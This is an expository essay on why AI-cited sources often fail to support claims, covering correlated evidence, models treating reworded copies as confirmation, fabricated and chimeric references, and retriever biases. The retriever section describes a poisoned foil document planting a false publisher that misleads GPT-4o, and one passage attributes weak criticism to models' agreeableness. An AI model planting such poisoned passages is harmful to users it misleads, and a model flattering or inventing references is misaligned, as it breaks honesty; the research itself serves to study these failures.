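For numerical estimates whose errors follow a bell curve, there is a simple formula. If any two of k estimates have errors with correlation ρ, together they are worth

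k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent estimates. As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of only 0.3, a thousand estimates are worth no more than 3.3 independent ones.

A copy of a claim is evidence for it if the person copying is less likely to pass on false claims than true ones. If an editor reprints every true story but only half of the false ones, each reprint doubles the odds that the story is true, as long as the editor's check is separate from the original reporter's. Many scientists presumably do some checking like this. Their checking was probably weak for the irrigation figures, since authors mostly give them in the first lines of an introduction to show that the topic matters, and rarely dispute them.

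Copying is also common outside science. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the matches they examined came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The figure is a minimum, because their sample left out many of the matching articles and their detector missed every rewording they tested it on.

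### What models do with repeated claims

A retrieval-augmented system that searches for irrigation's share of water use will find thousands of documents that give 70% and very few that report a measurement. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) built the GroupQA dataset to study whether such systems treat documents like these as independent sources. It contains 1,635 contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and 15,058 web documents that argue for one answer or the other.

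In the main experiment, a model first answered a question from memory. It then received up to ten documents that all argued for the opposite answer, and Naphade recorded whether it changed its answer. The documents were distinct web pages in one condition and GPT-4o's rewordings of a single page in the other.

| Model | Changed its answer: distinct pages | Changed its answer: one page reworded |
|---|---|---|
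| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

All four models changed their answers more often for the rewordings than for distinct pages, by 6 to 12 percentage points. But when a model did change its answer, it took fewer distinct pages (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than rewordings (1.7 to 2.2). With Llama, the rewordings led to more changed answers only after the first two documents.

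Naphade concludes that models confuse repetition with consensus. The experiment shows that they give rewordings considerable weight, but there are reasons to doubt that they give them more weight than distinct pages. With 200 questions, each difference between the two conditions has a standard error of about 4.6 points if we treat the conditions as separate samples. Two of the four differences are well under twice that. GroupQA also has on average only four or five pages on each side of a question, while GPT-4o can reword a page any number of times. The distinct pages may therefore have run out first, which would have given the rewordings more chances to change the answer. Distinct pages also aren't necessarily independent, since two websites can take a claim from the same press release.

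Repetition mattered less when the model started with one document on each side. Llama then needed more evidence to change its answer, and distinct pages affected it more than rewordings did, although some of the smaller models still responded more to rewordings. Order had a small effect. With only one document on each side, Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the document that agreed with it came first.

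Naphade also prompted Llama to identify the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each one to check. Llama identified the right document for only 26% of questions. That is better than guessing among about nine documents, but citations based on the model's own report of which document most influenced its answer would usually name the wrong source.

Repetition had different effects in other experiments. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models with made-up facts and sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals, but repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the preference. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) summarizes work by Ross and colleagues (2026), who found that duplicates and paraphrases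 hardly improved answers to questions about fictional material, while diverse documents helped a lot. The two results are compatible, because extra copies can sway a model that has to choose between conflicting claims without helping it find a correct answer.

Metales and colleagues tested exact copies separately from rewordings. They asked four models whether false claims about invented people were true. Because the people were invented, the models had only the reports to go on. Each percentage below is the share of 80 false claims that the model accepted. The last column gives the results with a note added that the three copies were reprints of one agency story.

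| Model | One report | Three copies | Three wordings | Three copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and made no significant use of the note. For Llama, the number of outlets mattered more than the number of copies. It accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the note too strongly. It accepted 64% of the claims when given one report and none when given three labeled reprints, even though three reprints are worth at least as much as one report. It rejected true claims in the same way, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story rather than as information about the number of sources.

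These models are all well behind the best of late 2026, and newer ones can account for dependence between reports almost perfectly when the prompt describes it. Shao and colleagues gave four recent models 2,976 small puzzles, each with six reports from two sources, and stated in the prompt how reliable and how strongly correlated the reports were. At a correlation of 0.3, where three agreeing reports are worth 1.702 independent ones, Claude Opus 5.5 weighted them at 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 1.702, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them at 2.64. Telling the two stronger models to count each source only once made their answers worse whenever the correlation was below 1, because they then discarded real evidence.

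Search results don't state how correlated their sources are, so a model has to recognize the dependence and then account for it. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, found that GPT-5.5 could recognize dependence without accounting for it. In one case, about the migraine drug erenumab, the model had a report from a clinical trial called STRIVE and then received either a later analysis of the same trial or a report from a separate trial, ARISE. When they asked directly which of the two was independent, it chose ARISE in all ten attempts. When they asked it in five separate sessions to weigh the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration every time. The result was the same for two other drug treatments. The model did correctly treat exact repeats as adding no evidence.

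An instruction to group reports by trial largely fixed the double counting. In two further cases, GPT-5.5 counted the same trial twice in four of five attempts without the instruction and never with it. With the instruction, it still gave credit to the separate trial. Five medical topics are too few to estimate how often the error occurs in practice. Krishna and colleagues also supplied the trial identifiers, which a search system would have to find itself.

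The search system can also create repetition where the literature has none. Retrievers usually work with short passages, so one long document may reach the model as several separate items. Liu, Zhou and Wang showed four small open-weight models 160 words from a single source, either as one record or as four. Splitting the text without changing the words or their order raised the probability a model gave to the supported answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging the words of four separate sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

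## Sources that are cited together, and references models write from memory

Since the 1960s, researchers have sorted scientific papers by subject without reading them, by counting which references appear together. These counts measure co-occurrence directly, so they are useful for studying what can and can't be inferred from it about support. A language model trained on millions of reference lists could learn the same patterns, then write references from memory that fit a topic whether or not they support the claim.

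### Bibliographic coupling and co-citation

Two papers are bibliographically coupled if their reference lists have a work in common. Kessler (1963) defined each shared reference as one unit of coupling. In *Bibliographic coupling between scientific papers*, published the same year, he used a computer to sort a large number of papers into groups by coupling. He reported that the papers in each group showed "a high degree of logical correlation".

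Two works are co-cited when a third work cites both, and their co-citation count is the number of works that do so. Henry Small proposed the measure in 1973, using papers from particle physics as his example. According to *Research Fronts 2014* (2014), a report on active research areas, he concluded that works cited together tend to share a subject or to contain ideas that authors connect. The coupling between two papers depends on their reference lists, so it is fixed once both are published, but their co-citation count can grow as later works cite both.

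Raw counts favor famous works, since two papers with thousands of citations each will share some citers by chance. Researchers therefore adjust for how often each work is cited. If a papers cite work A, b papers cite work B, and c papers cite both, two common versions are

cosine = c / √(a × b)

Jaccard = c / (a + b − c).

Suppose 100 papers cite A, 64 cite B, and 40 cite both. The raw count is 40. The cosine is 40/√(100 × 64), or 0.5. The Jaccard index divides 40 by the number of papers that cite A or B, which is 100 + 64 − 40 = 124, and gives about 0.32. If A and B had 10,000 citations each and still only 40 papers cited both, the cosine would fall to 0.004.

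Both measures hide an asymmetry. Of the papers that cite B, 62.5% also cite A, but only 40% of the papers that cite A also cite B. The cosine is the geometric mean of these two percentages.

### Why co-citation can't establish support

A high co-citation score shows that authors who cite one work tend to cite the other, presumably because they see the two as related. This makes the score a reasonable measure of perceived relatedness, but it has limits. *Citation analysis*, an encyclopedia article from the International Society for Knowledge Organization, points out that searching by citations assumes a subject relation between the citing and cited documents. Researchers can't confirm this relation just by counting shared words, because word counts need validating too. Copying also inflates co-citation counts, because an author who takes two works from someone else's reference list adds one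 to the pair's count without having judged whether they belong together.

A source supports a particular sentence, and the formulas don't include that sentence. A and B have a cosine of 0.5 whether they are cited for "the drug works" or "the drug doesn't work". If two large trials of the drug reached opposite results, careful reviewers will cite both, so the pair's score will be high, but at most one of the trials supports the sentence "the drug works".

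A low co-citation score is equally weak evidence that a paper doesn't support a claim. In Greenberg's study of a muscle disease, authors mostly ignored the papers that conflicted with the accepted belief. Those papers would have low co-citation scores with the famous ones, even though they contained some of the best evidence on the question.

Co-citation can still help a search, because a work often cited with a good source is more likely to be worth reading than one picked at random. Niimi notes that early citation recommendation programs relied on document similarity and co-citation. Someone still had to read the recommended papers before citing them.

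### What models cite when they have no search tool

*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) tested what models cite from memory. It used 166 machine learning papers from four leading conferences, all posted online after GPT-4's training data ended. The model received each paper's author and conference details, abstract and introduction, with the citations anonymized, and had to suggest a work for each citation.

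Over five runs, about 64% of GPT-4's suggested references matched a record in Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. About 17% appeared somewhere in the paper's real reference list, and 7% were the exact work the paper cited at that point. The last figure rises to 13% if we exclude places where the paper cited several works at once, because one-to-one matching is impossible there.

The real works GPT-4 suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the papers' original references. Some of this gap could be a filtering effect, because only real works have citation counts and GPT-4 tended to invent a reference where the original was obscure. But when Algaba and colleagues compared each real suggestion with the work originally cited in the same place, the gap was still 1,257. It also persisted after they controlled for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors.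 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

They then checked whether the suggestions were merely famous by looking at how the suggested papers fit into the real citation network. More than half of the suggested papers that exist were not cited in the original paper but were linked by a citation to one of its real references or to another suggestion. Only a small fraction had no such link. In one example, GPT-4 made three linked suggestions of this kind. Two were connected to the paper's real references, by seven links in total, and the third only to other suggestions.

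This evidence is weaker than it looks. Famous machine learning papers have links to much of the field, so a list of them chosen with little regard for the topic might also look well connected.

In a follow-up, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) compared references suggested by GPT-4o with those in real papers. They gave the model the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 papers from all fields and asked for as many references as each paper had. About 43% of the roughly 275,000 suggestions matched a database record. Some 90% of the matched suggestions were among the top 10% most cited papers of their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references.

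For comparison, the researchers shuffled the real references among papers in the same field. The citation graphs of GPT-4o's suggestions closely resembled those of the human reference lists and differed clearly from those of the shuffled ones. But the fields were as broad as "biology" or "medicine", and the shuffled references weren't matched to the suggestions on citation count, so fame could still explain some of the links.

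The titles are better evidence that GPT-4o was choosing by topic. The researchers used a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. The suggested titles were about as close to the paper's title and abstract as the human references were, and much closer than the shuffled references. Choosing papers only for their fame wouldn't produce that result. But the invented references were slightly closer than the real ones, even though a reference that doesn't exist can't support a claim.

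*Structurally Human, Semantically Biased* used the same 10,000 papers to test whether a classifier could tell GPT-4o's lists from human ones. The classifier did poorly using the shape of the citation graph, although this was enough to identify random lists easily. It did much better using the content of the titles and abstracts. GPT-4o had apparently learned more about which kinds of papers are linked to each other than about which ones a particular author would choose.

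All of these studies use the citations people chose as the standard, so they don't measure whether a source supports the claim. A model may suggest a different paper that supports the sentence just as well, and the paper originally cited may not support it at all, as with about 8% of quotations in medicine.

### Popularity, age and criticism

The reason for a citation matters too, because an author may cite a paper to disagree with it. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed whole citation sentences from 1,746 papers presented at three language-processing conferences in 2025, leaving 63,944 gaps that had held 132,913 citations. Six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, received the sentences before and after each gap, the section heading, details of the paper and the number of works cited. They had to write a replacement sentence and name real papers to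 cite in it.

Another model then labeled every original and replacement sentence as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the cited work. Its input included the citing sentence but nothing about the cited paper, so the labels describe how an author presents a source. "Supporting" therefore doesn't mean here, as it has so far, that the source backs the claim. The model's labels matched the majority label of three human annotators moderately well (a kappa of 0.60).

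Human authors wrote contrasting sentences 19% of the time, and the models did so 11% to 17% of the time. When the human sentence was contrasting, the model's replacement was also contrasting in only 35% to 51% of cases, and was supporting in 12.5% to 31%. The models replaced a supporting sentence with a contrasting one in 4% to 8% of cases. A second judge found a larger shortage of criticism, and giving GPT-5.1 live web search made almost no difference.

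Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the models' well-known tendency to be agreeable may be responsible. Missing information could be another reason, since the human author knew the paper's whole argument while the models had little more than two neighboring sentences. If those sentences don't show which work the author disputes, a model might reasonably write something neutral or positive.

The models again preferred popular papers, most of all in supporting sentences. There, DeepSeek's choices had about 4.5 times as many citations as the human ones, and GPT-5.1's had 3.6 times as many. The gap was much smaller in contrasting sentences, and two models chose less-cited papers than humans did. (The paper's abstract suggests that the preference for popular work is strongest in contrasting sentences, but its results show the reverse.)

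Papers that human authors criticized were on average 2.25 years old, compared with 2.93 years for papers they cited in support. The models' contrasting citations were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the human ones, a larger gap than for the other two kinds of citation. Models can't cite papers published after their training data ends, but this pattern remained when the researchers considered only works published before every model's training data ended.

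These comparisons match sentences by label, not by position, so if a model writes a supporting sentence where the author wrote a critical one, its citation is compared with human supporting citations elsewhere. Some of the gap in popularity could therefore arise because models and human authors write supporting sentences in different places.

Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of the cases where the researchers could trace a connection between the authors, compared with at most 1.6% for the models. People often cite authors they know, and this too has little to do with whether a source supports the claim. The models seem to have replaced some of this habit with a preference for famous sources.

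A preference for famous papers doesn't always lead to worse support, because a famous paper is usually the right one to cite for its main finding. The preference does more harm when the best evidence is recent or obscure, or when a famous paper on the topic doesn't make the particular claim. Measuring that harm would require reading the suggested papers, as the medical coders did.

### How models put together references that don't exist

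In the masked-citation study, between 18% and 60% of the models' references had no match in the database. Some of the unmatched references were real, since 13% of the human references had no match either, but models clearly invent references. In Niimi's experiment, GPT-4.1 produced 100 computer science references, of which 15 were completely correct, 17 matched no known paper, and 68 pointed to a real paper but had some details wrong.

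GPT-4.1 usually got the title and first author right even for less-cited papers, but it got co-authors and journal names right reliably only for papers with about 1,000 citations or more. These details rarely appear outside reference lists, so the model has seen them less often.

GPT-4.1 made errors even when citing very famous papers. It gave the wrong journal for the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which had over 12,000 citations, and dated it to 2023 instead of 2020. Niimi concludes that the model barely learns publication years, since their accuracy was unrelated to citation count. The prompt may partly explain the wrong years, because it asked for "recent" papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. The four errors that Niimi prints in detail are all dated 2023.

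Some invented references combine parts of several real ones. When Niimi asked about a marketing technique, GPT-4.1 produced a reference with a title that began like one real paper's, some of another paper's authors, and the name of a real journal. In a second case, it listed most of the authors correctly for a famous paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, but added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title. Niimi attributes this to interference between similar records in the model's memory.

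Published papers contain the same kind of mixture. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the reference lists of 50 survey papers about language models. Of 9,012 scholarly references, 13 were fabricated, and nine of these were what İlter calls chimeric, meaning that they combined plausible elements, some taken from real publications, into a publication that doesn't exist. Here is one of the nine beside the paper it resembles:

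| | Fabricated reference | Real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases* | *Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases ...* (shortened) |
| Authors | Schramowski, Ceyda Turan, Nora Andersen | Schramowski, Cigdem Turan, Nico Andersen and two others |
| Journal | *Patterns*, 2022 | *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2022 |

The surnames belong together, and so do the topic and the year. Two other chimeric references each had the correct identifier for the real paper it distorted, so a program that only checked whether the identifier worked would have approved them. An automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine.

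These cases suggest that fabricated references often, but not always, recombine elements that tend to occur together. Some of İlter's fabricated references paired a real system with generic author names such as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa", which have no particular connection to the subject. A proper test would take pairs of elements from many fabricated references, such as an author and a journal, and compare how often they appear together in real references with how often pairs drawn at random from the same subject do. A higher count for the fabricated pairs would show that the model was drawing on particular combinations and not just on general patterns in the field.

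### How many fabricated references reach published papers

The largest count, in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The researchers searched for each title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some references failed such checks even before language models came into wide use, because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers measured how far the failure rate rose above that earlier level.

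By August 2025, this excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Extending the trend to the end of the year gives a statistical estimate of 146,932 fabricated references for 2025, without identifying which references are fabricated. Language models are the likely cause, because the excess was larger in subfields where the wording of abstracts suggested heavier use of them (correlation 0.44).

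The method probably misses some fabrications. It checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. It also accepts a title that several papers cite, even if nobody can find the work. The made-up reference from a publisher's template would pass because it has about 400 citations. As authors copy fabricated references from each other, more of those references will look real.

Another audit of PubMed Central, published in *The Lancet*, found a far lower rate of fake references. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the audit found about 4,000 likely fakes among 97.1 million references in papers from January 2023 to February 2026. That is one in 24,000, compared with about one in 370 in Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025. Both audits found a steep rise, so some of the difference comes from the *Lancet*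 audit's longer period, which includes early months when fabrication was rarer. The choice of references probably matters more. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the *Lancet* audit verified only references with a DOI or PubMed ID, the standard identifiers for papers. It left out more than 28 million references without one and could have missed fakes among them, because an invented paper has no identifier of its own.

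Audits can also count real references as missing. İlter first reported that 17% of citations in the 50 surveys were untraceable, then corrected the figure to 0.14%. İlter had extracted the references from PDF files, which often loses spaces or runs identifiers into the text that follows, and had counted the damaged references as missing. None of the 939 citations originally classified as untraceable corresponded to a fabricated reference.

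Fabricated references also give credit unevenly. Zhao and colleagues found that the names in them were 22% less likely than those in real references to match any existing researcher. When a name did match, that researcher had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers credited in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that models suggested some of those references too. But papers with fabricated references tend to come from less experienced authors, who might cite famous researchers anyway. The study matched comparison papers on date, field and length of reference list, but not on the authors' experience.

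Peer review removes few fabricated references. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85% of the fabricated references remained in the published version. Each one, along with any copies, can then enter the training data of later models.

All of these audits check whether a cited work exists, which is much easier to establish than whether it supports the claim. A reference list can pass all of them even if none of its papers support the claims they are cited for.

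### When a few sources get most of the citations

Models writing references from memory repeat some of the same works across papers. In the study of 10,000 papers, 28.7% of the real works that GPT-4o suggested overlapped between papers. AI search tools cite web pages, so the comparable measure for them is the share of citations that go to the most-cited websites.

A tool that takes most of its citations from one site can still cite more accurately than a tool that cites many, because one large site can hold good pages on thousands of subjects. Suppose two tools each answer 100 questions with one citation per answer. The first cites an online encyclopedia 80 times and other sites 20 times, and 95 of its citations support the answer. The second cites 100 different sites, and 60 of its citations support the answer.

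To interpret a concentration of citations on one site, we need to know where the supporting pages are. If 80% of the pages that answer these questions are on the encyclopedia's site, a tool that chose purely by support would cite that site about 80% of the time. If only 30% are there and the tool still cites the site much more often than that, something else must be influencing its choices, such as the site's popularity or its position in search results. Even then, its citations could all be correct, since it might choose the encyclopedia whenever several pages support the answer equally well.

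Concentration matters more for independence. If many answers depend on one website, an error there affects all of them, and a reader who checks one answer against another may be comparing two answers drawn from the same site. The irrigation figures show how this can happen, since the literature relied heavily on one database with large gaps.

### Testing whether models cite a source for its companions

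The citation-graph studies look at direct links, where one paper cites another. They don't test whether a model cites a source because other authors often cite it together with a good one. A co-citation analysis of AI answers could count the pairs of sources each answer cites, but the counts alone would do little to explain why two sources appear together. Both may support the answers' claims, both may be famous, or the search component may have fetched both.

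An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would take a sentence that source A supports and find two other sources on the same topic, B and C, that don't support it. Human authors should often cite B with A but rarely cite C with A. Otherwise, B and C should be as alike as possible in citation count, age, journal and shared wording with the sentence. The researchers would delete any mention of one source in another and give the model all three texts in random order, so it wouldn't have to search for them. If the model wrongly cites B more often than C, the reason is probably in part that B is often cited with A.

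Repeating the test with newer papers would check this. If authors began citing A and B together only after the model's training data ended, the model can't have learned the association from their reference lists, and its preference for B should disappear. If the preference remains, the model must be citing B because of something in B's text.

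## What search components rank first: matching names or the answer

Unlike a model writing from memory, a retrieval-augmented system can cite only the passages that its search component returns. If the search ranks a page that repeats the right names above a page that answers the question, the model may never receive the page with the answer.

### How retrievers score a passage

BM25, the standard word-matching formula, adds up the following amount for each word t in the query:

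IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / [f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/A)]

In this formula, f is the number of times the word appears in the document, L is the document's length, and A is the average document length in the collection. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is large for rare words and close to zero for words that nearly every document contains. The constant k₁ controls how much repetition counts, and b controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long documents. When k₁ = 0.9, a common setting, a word that appears three times in a document of average length counts 1.46 times as much as a word that appears once.

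Suppose someone asks, "Who is the publisher of the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*?" The answer, Ubisoft, isn't in the query, so BM25 gives a document no credit for containing it. A program that reduces "publisher" and "published" to the same stem would give some credit to "Ubisoft published *Assassin's Creed Unity*", but it would give about as much to "A magazine published a review of *Assassin's Creed Unity*".

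Dense retrievers, like the one Lewis and colleagues used, turn the query and each passage into vectors, or lists of numbers, and score the passage by the dot product of the two. Training moves the vectors of texts with related meanings closer together, so a dense retriever can match "sister city" with "twinned", which BM25 can't. But like BM25, it doesn't separately test whether a passage supports a claim.

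Some dense retrievers, such as Contriever, build a passage's vector by averaging one vector for each of its n words. The score is then

q · (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n = (q · v₁ + … + q · vₙ)/n,

which is the average of the words' separate scores, so unrelated sentences pull it down. Suppose the words of a sentence that answers the query score 1 on average, and those of eight unrelated sentences of the same length score 0.1. The whole passage scores (1 + 8 × 0.1)/9, or 0.2. A one-sentence document that only mentions the game will beat it if its words score more than 0.2 on average.

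### Pairs of documents that differ in one respect

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested what retrievers respond to using Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked facts as a subject, a relation and an object. They turned these facts into queries. For example, the fact that Ubisoft published *Assassin's Creed Unity* became "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?" They used only facts whose subject and object appeared together in exactly one sentence of the article, so they could move or remove that evidence sentence without leaving a second copy of the answer.

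Each test used 250 queries, with two documents for each query.

| Test | First document | Second document | Which contains the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer presence | opens with the evidence sentence | opens with another sentence about the same subject | first only |
| Position | evidence sentence at the start | evidence sentence at the end | both |
| Literal match | uses the query's form of a name ("Seyhun") | uses a longer form ("Houshang Seyhoun") | both |
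| Brevity | evidence sentence alone | evidence sentence and the rest of the article | both |
| Repetition | evidence sentence and two more that repeat the name | evidence sentence and two that don't | both |

For each test, the researchers divided the average difference between the two documents' scores by its standard error. With 250 pairs, this t-statistic is significant if it is above 1.97 or below −1.97.

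Only the answer test compares a supporting source with one that merely shares its subject. For the query about the sister city of Leonessa, an Italian town, one document opened by stating that Leonessa is twinned with Gonesse, and the other opened by describing where Leonessa is. The retrievers Dragon+ and Dragon RoBERTa most clearly favored the document with the answer. The original Contriever, which was trained without labeled questions and passages, tended to score the document without the answer higher.

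In the other four tests, the retrievers consistently favored the first document, with t-statistics of about 13 to 17 for literal matches. Both documents contain the answer, so either one would support the claim, and a reader checking a citation may well prefer the shorter one. But these preferences do harm when the short, repetitive document lacks the answer.

Fayyaz and colleagues point out that these features often had larger t-statistics than the presence of the answer. That comparison depends on how much text each test changed. The brevity test removed almost an entire article, while the answer test replaced one sentence.

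### The combined test

The researchers then tested whether these preferences outweighed the presence of the answer. For *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the document without the answer, called the foil, contained the game's title twice, followed by the statement that the game "received mixed reviews upon its release". The other document had the answer, a sentence naming Ubisoft as the publisher, between two copies of the same four sentences about Isa, a town in Nigeria.

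Two retrievers, RetroMAE and the original Contriever, each scored the document with the answer higher in 0.4% of pairs. The figure was 0.8% for both a fine-tuned Contriever and Dragon RoBERTa, 1.2% for Dragon+ and 2.4% for COCO-DR. Two retrievers that need more compute did only slightly better, with 7.6% for ColBERTv2 and 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B. ColBERTv2 keeps a separate vector for each word, finds the best match in the document for each query word, and adds up those matches. Unrelated sentences don't dilute that sum, so dilution can't be the whole explanation.

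To measure the effect on answers, Fayyaz and colleagues gave two OpenAI models one document per question. They also made a poisoned version of the foil by adding a sentence with a false answer, in this case that Electronic Arts had published the game. Five of the six retrievers they tested on this version always ranked it above the document with the evidence, and the sixth did so 98.8% of the time.

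| Document given to the model | Correct answers, GPT-4o-mini | Correct answers, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence document | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| None | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Foil without an answer | 44.0% | 62.8% |
| Foil with a false answer | 32.0% | 30.8% |

The poisoned document lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 34 percentage points compared with no document. The model repeated the false publisher partly because the prompt instructed it to answer from the document. The plain foil lowered accuracy only slightly compared with no document, and part of that loss came from answers in which the model declined to guess. Accuracy was 31 points lower with the plain foil than with the evidence document, so a bad ranking did harm mainly by depriving the model of the evidence.

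The experiment didn't call for citations. The foil doesn't contain the answer, so when GPT-4o answered correctly with the foil, it must have relied mostly on memory. If it had cited the foil for those answers, each citation would have been on topic but wouldn't have supported the answer.

### What the failure rates mean

A score of 1% in the combined test overstates how often these retrievers miss the answer in ordinary searches. On real questions from Google users, with 2.7 million passages to search, the five fine-tuned retrievers placed 68% to 75% of the right passages among their first ten results. Fayyaz and colleagues designed the combined test to make retrievers fail, and few real documents put one sentence about a video game between two identical descriptions of a Nigerian town. A system that passes ten passages to the model can include both the foil and the evidence, so foils do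 the most harm when there are enough of them to push the evidence off the list.

The preferences do seem to affect ordinary searches. Of the 60 retrieval failures the researchers examined, 33 involved a long document, 11 involved a preference for literal matches, and only two involved the answer's position. The test therefore identifies real weaknesses but greatly exaggerates how often they determine the results of a search.

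The answer test is the best evidence that some retrievers respond to support, but it has another possible explanation. The sentence about Gonesse contains both the answer and the word "twinned", which is close in meaning to "sister city". A retriever could rank the sentence higher because of that word, regardless of whether it names a town. To separate the two explanations, a test would have to change the answer while keeping the relation the same.

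### Retrievers that search for the answer they expect

Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight retrievers on 1,000 facts each. For a query about Mukul Roy's country of citizenship, they first measured the probabilities that the language model inside each retriever assigned to "India" and "Bulgaria" as endings to "Mukul Roy is a citizen of". They kept only facts for which the model assigned the recorded answer a higher probability than the alternative.

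They then compared pairs of sentences such as "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Both state a citizenship, so a retriever that matched only the person and the relation should rank neither consistently higher. All eight retrievers ranked the sentence with the expected country higher most of the time, from 62.5% for DPR, an early dense retriever, to 94.6% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

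In a harder test, retrievers ranked pairs of sentences such as "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria" and "Mukul Roy died in India". Only the first addresses the query, but the retrievers ranked the second higher in 36.6% to 65.0% of cases. Qwen3-Embedding-8B again had the highest rate. Its rate was 75% in the half of cases where its prior for the answer was strongest and 55% in the other half.

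Some of this is reasonable inference. When the query asked for an organization's country, the competing sentence might give its headquarters location, which is good evidence of the country, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B favored such sentences 97.7% of the time. The rate was 41.1% when the query asked for a birthplace and the competing sentence might give a place of death. The Bulgarian sentence is also false, and a reader may be better off without it. But the same preference would lower the ranking of a correct passage about a fact that had changed since training. Avigad and colleagues also found this preference on questions with several correct answers, where retrievers ranked passages containing the answer they had learned in training above passages containing other correct answers.

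Parametric memory can therefore affect a citation before the generator reads any passages. A model might take its answer entirely from the passages it receives, and so cite them faithfully, even though the retriever ranked those passages higher because they contained the answer stored in its own parameters.

### Rewriting queries, changing the training and reranking

Many search systems have a language model rewrite the query before searching. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Fayyaz's document pairs. Simple rewriting cut the average t-statistic for the four preferences from 8.72 to 4.02, but it hardly helped in the combined test, where COCO-DR rose from 2.0% to 3.6% and two other retrievers didn't improve. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rewriting mainly made the scores noisier, because the scores became more closely related to the answer's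 position and to repetition of the query's words.

HyDE worked better. In this method, a language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the query, and the retriever looks for documents similar to that passage. COCO-DR's score rose to 20%, but the other two retrievers reached only 2.8% and 4.0%. COCO-DR reached 26% when the researchers first trained the language model on the article behind each pair, but a real system couldn't do this unless the right article had already been identified. The imaginary passage can name Ubisoft if the model learned the publisher's name in training, so some of the gain may come from searching for an expected answer.

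Changing the training data can reduce the preference for early text. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) compares versions of one small retriever in an otherwise identical question-answering system. Training on answers spread evenly through the text, rather than concentrated in one part, made the system's accuracy 77% to 84% less dependent on the answer's position. But *PosIR* (2026), a benchmark that varies position and length separately, found position bias in most of the embedding models it tested, which produce the vectors for dense retrieval. The bias grew with document length, and one model favored the end of the text.

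Rerankers address a more basic limitation of dense retrievers, which compute each passage's vector without the query. A reranker processes the query and passage together, so it could detect that "published by Ubisoft" answers the query. It is too slow to run on a whole collection, so it reorders only the retriever's top candidates. One reranker, monoT5, is a language model trained to output "true" for relevant passages and "false" for others, and its score is the probability of "true". It is trained on relevance labels, so it doesn't separately check whether a passage supports a claim either.

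*Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (Meng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much rerankers help on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The tests used a search agent, a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again. With BM25 alone, a small agent answered 57.2% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 68.9% when monoT5 reordered the top 50 passages from each search. A reranker that reasons in writing before it decides did no better. In one case, it read the separate keywords "radiation" and "protein" as a single phrase and misjudged the passage.

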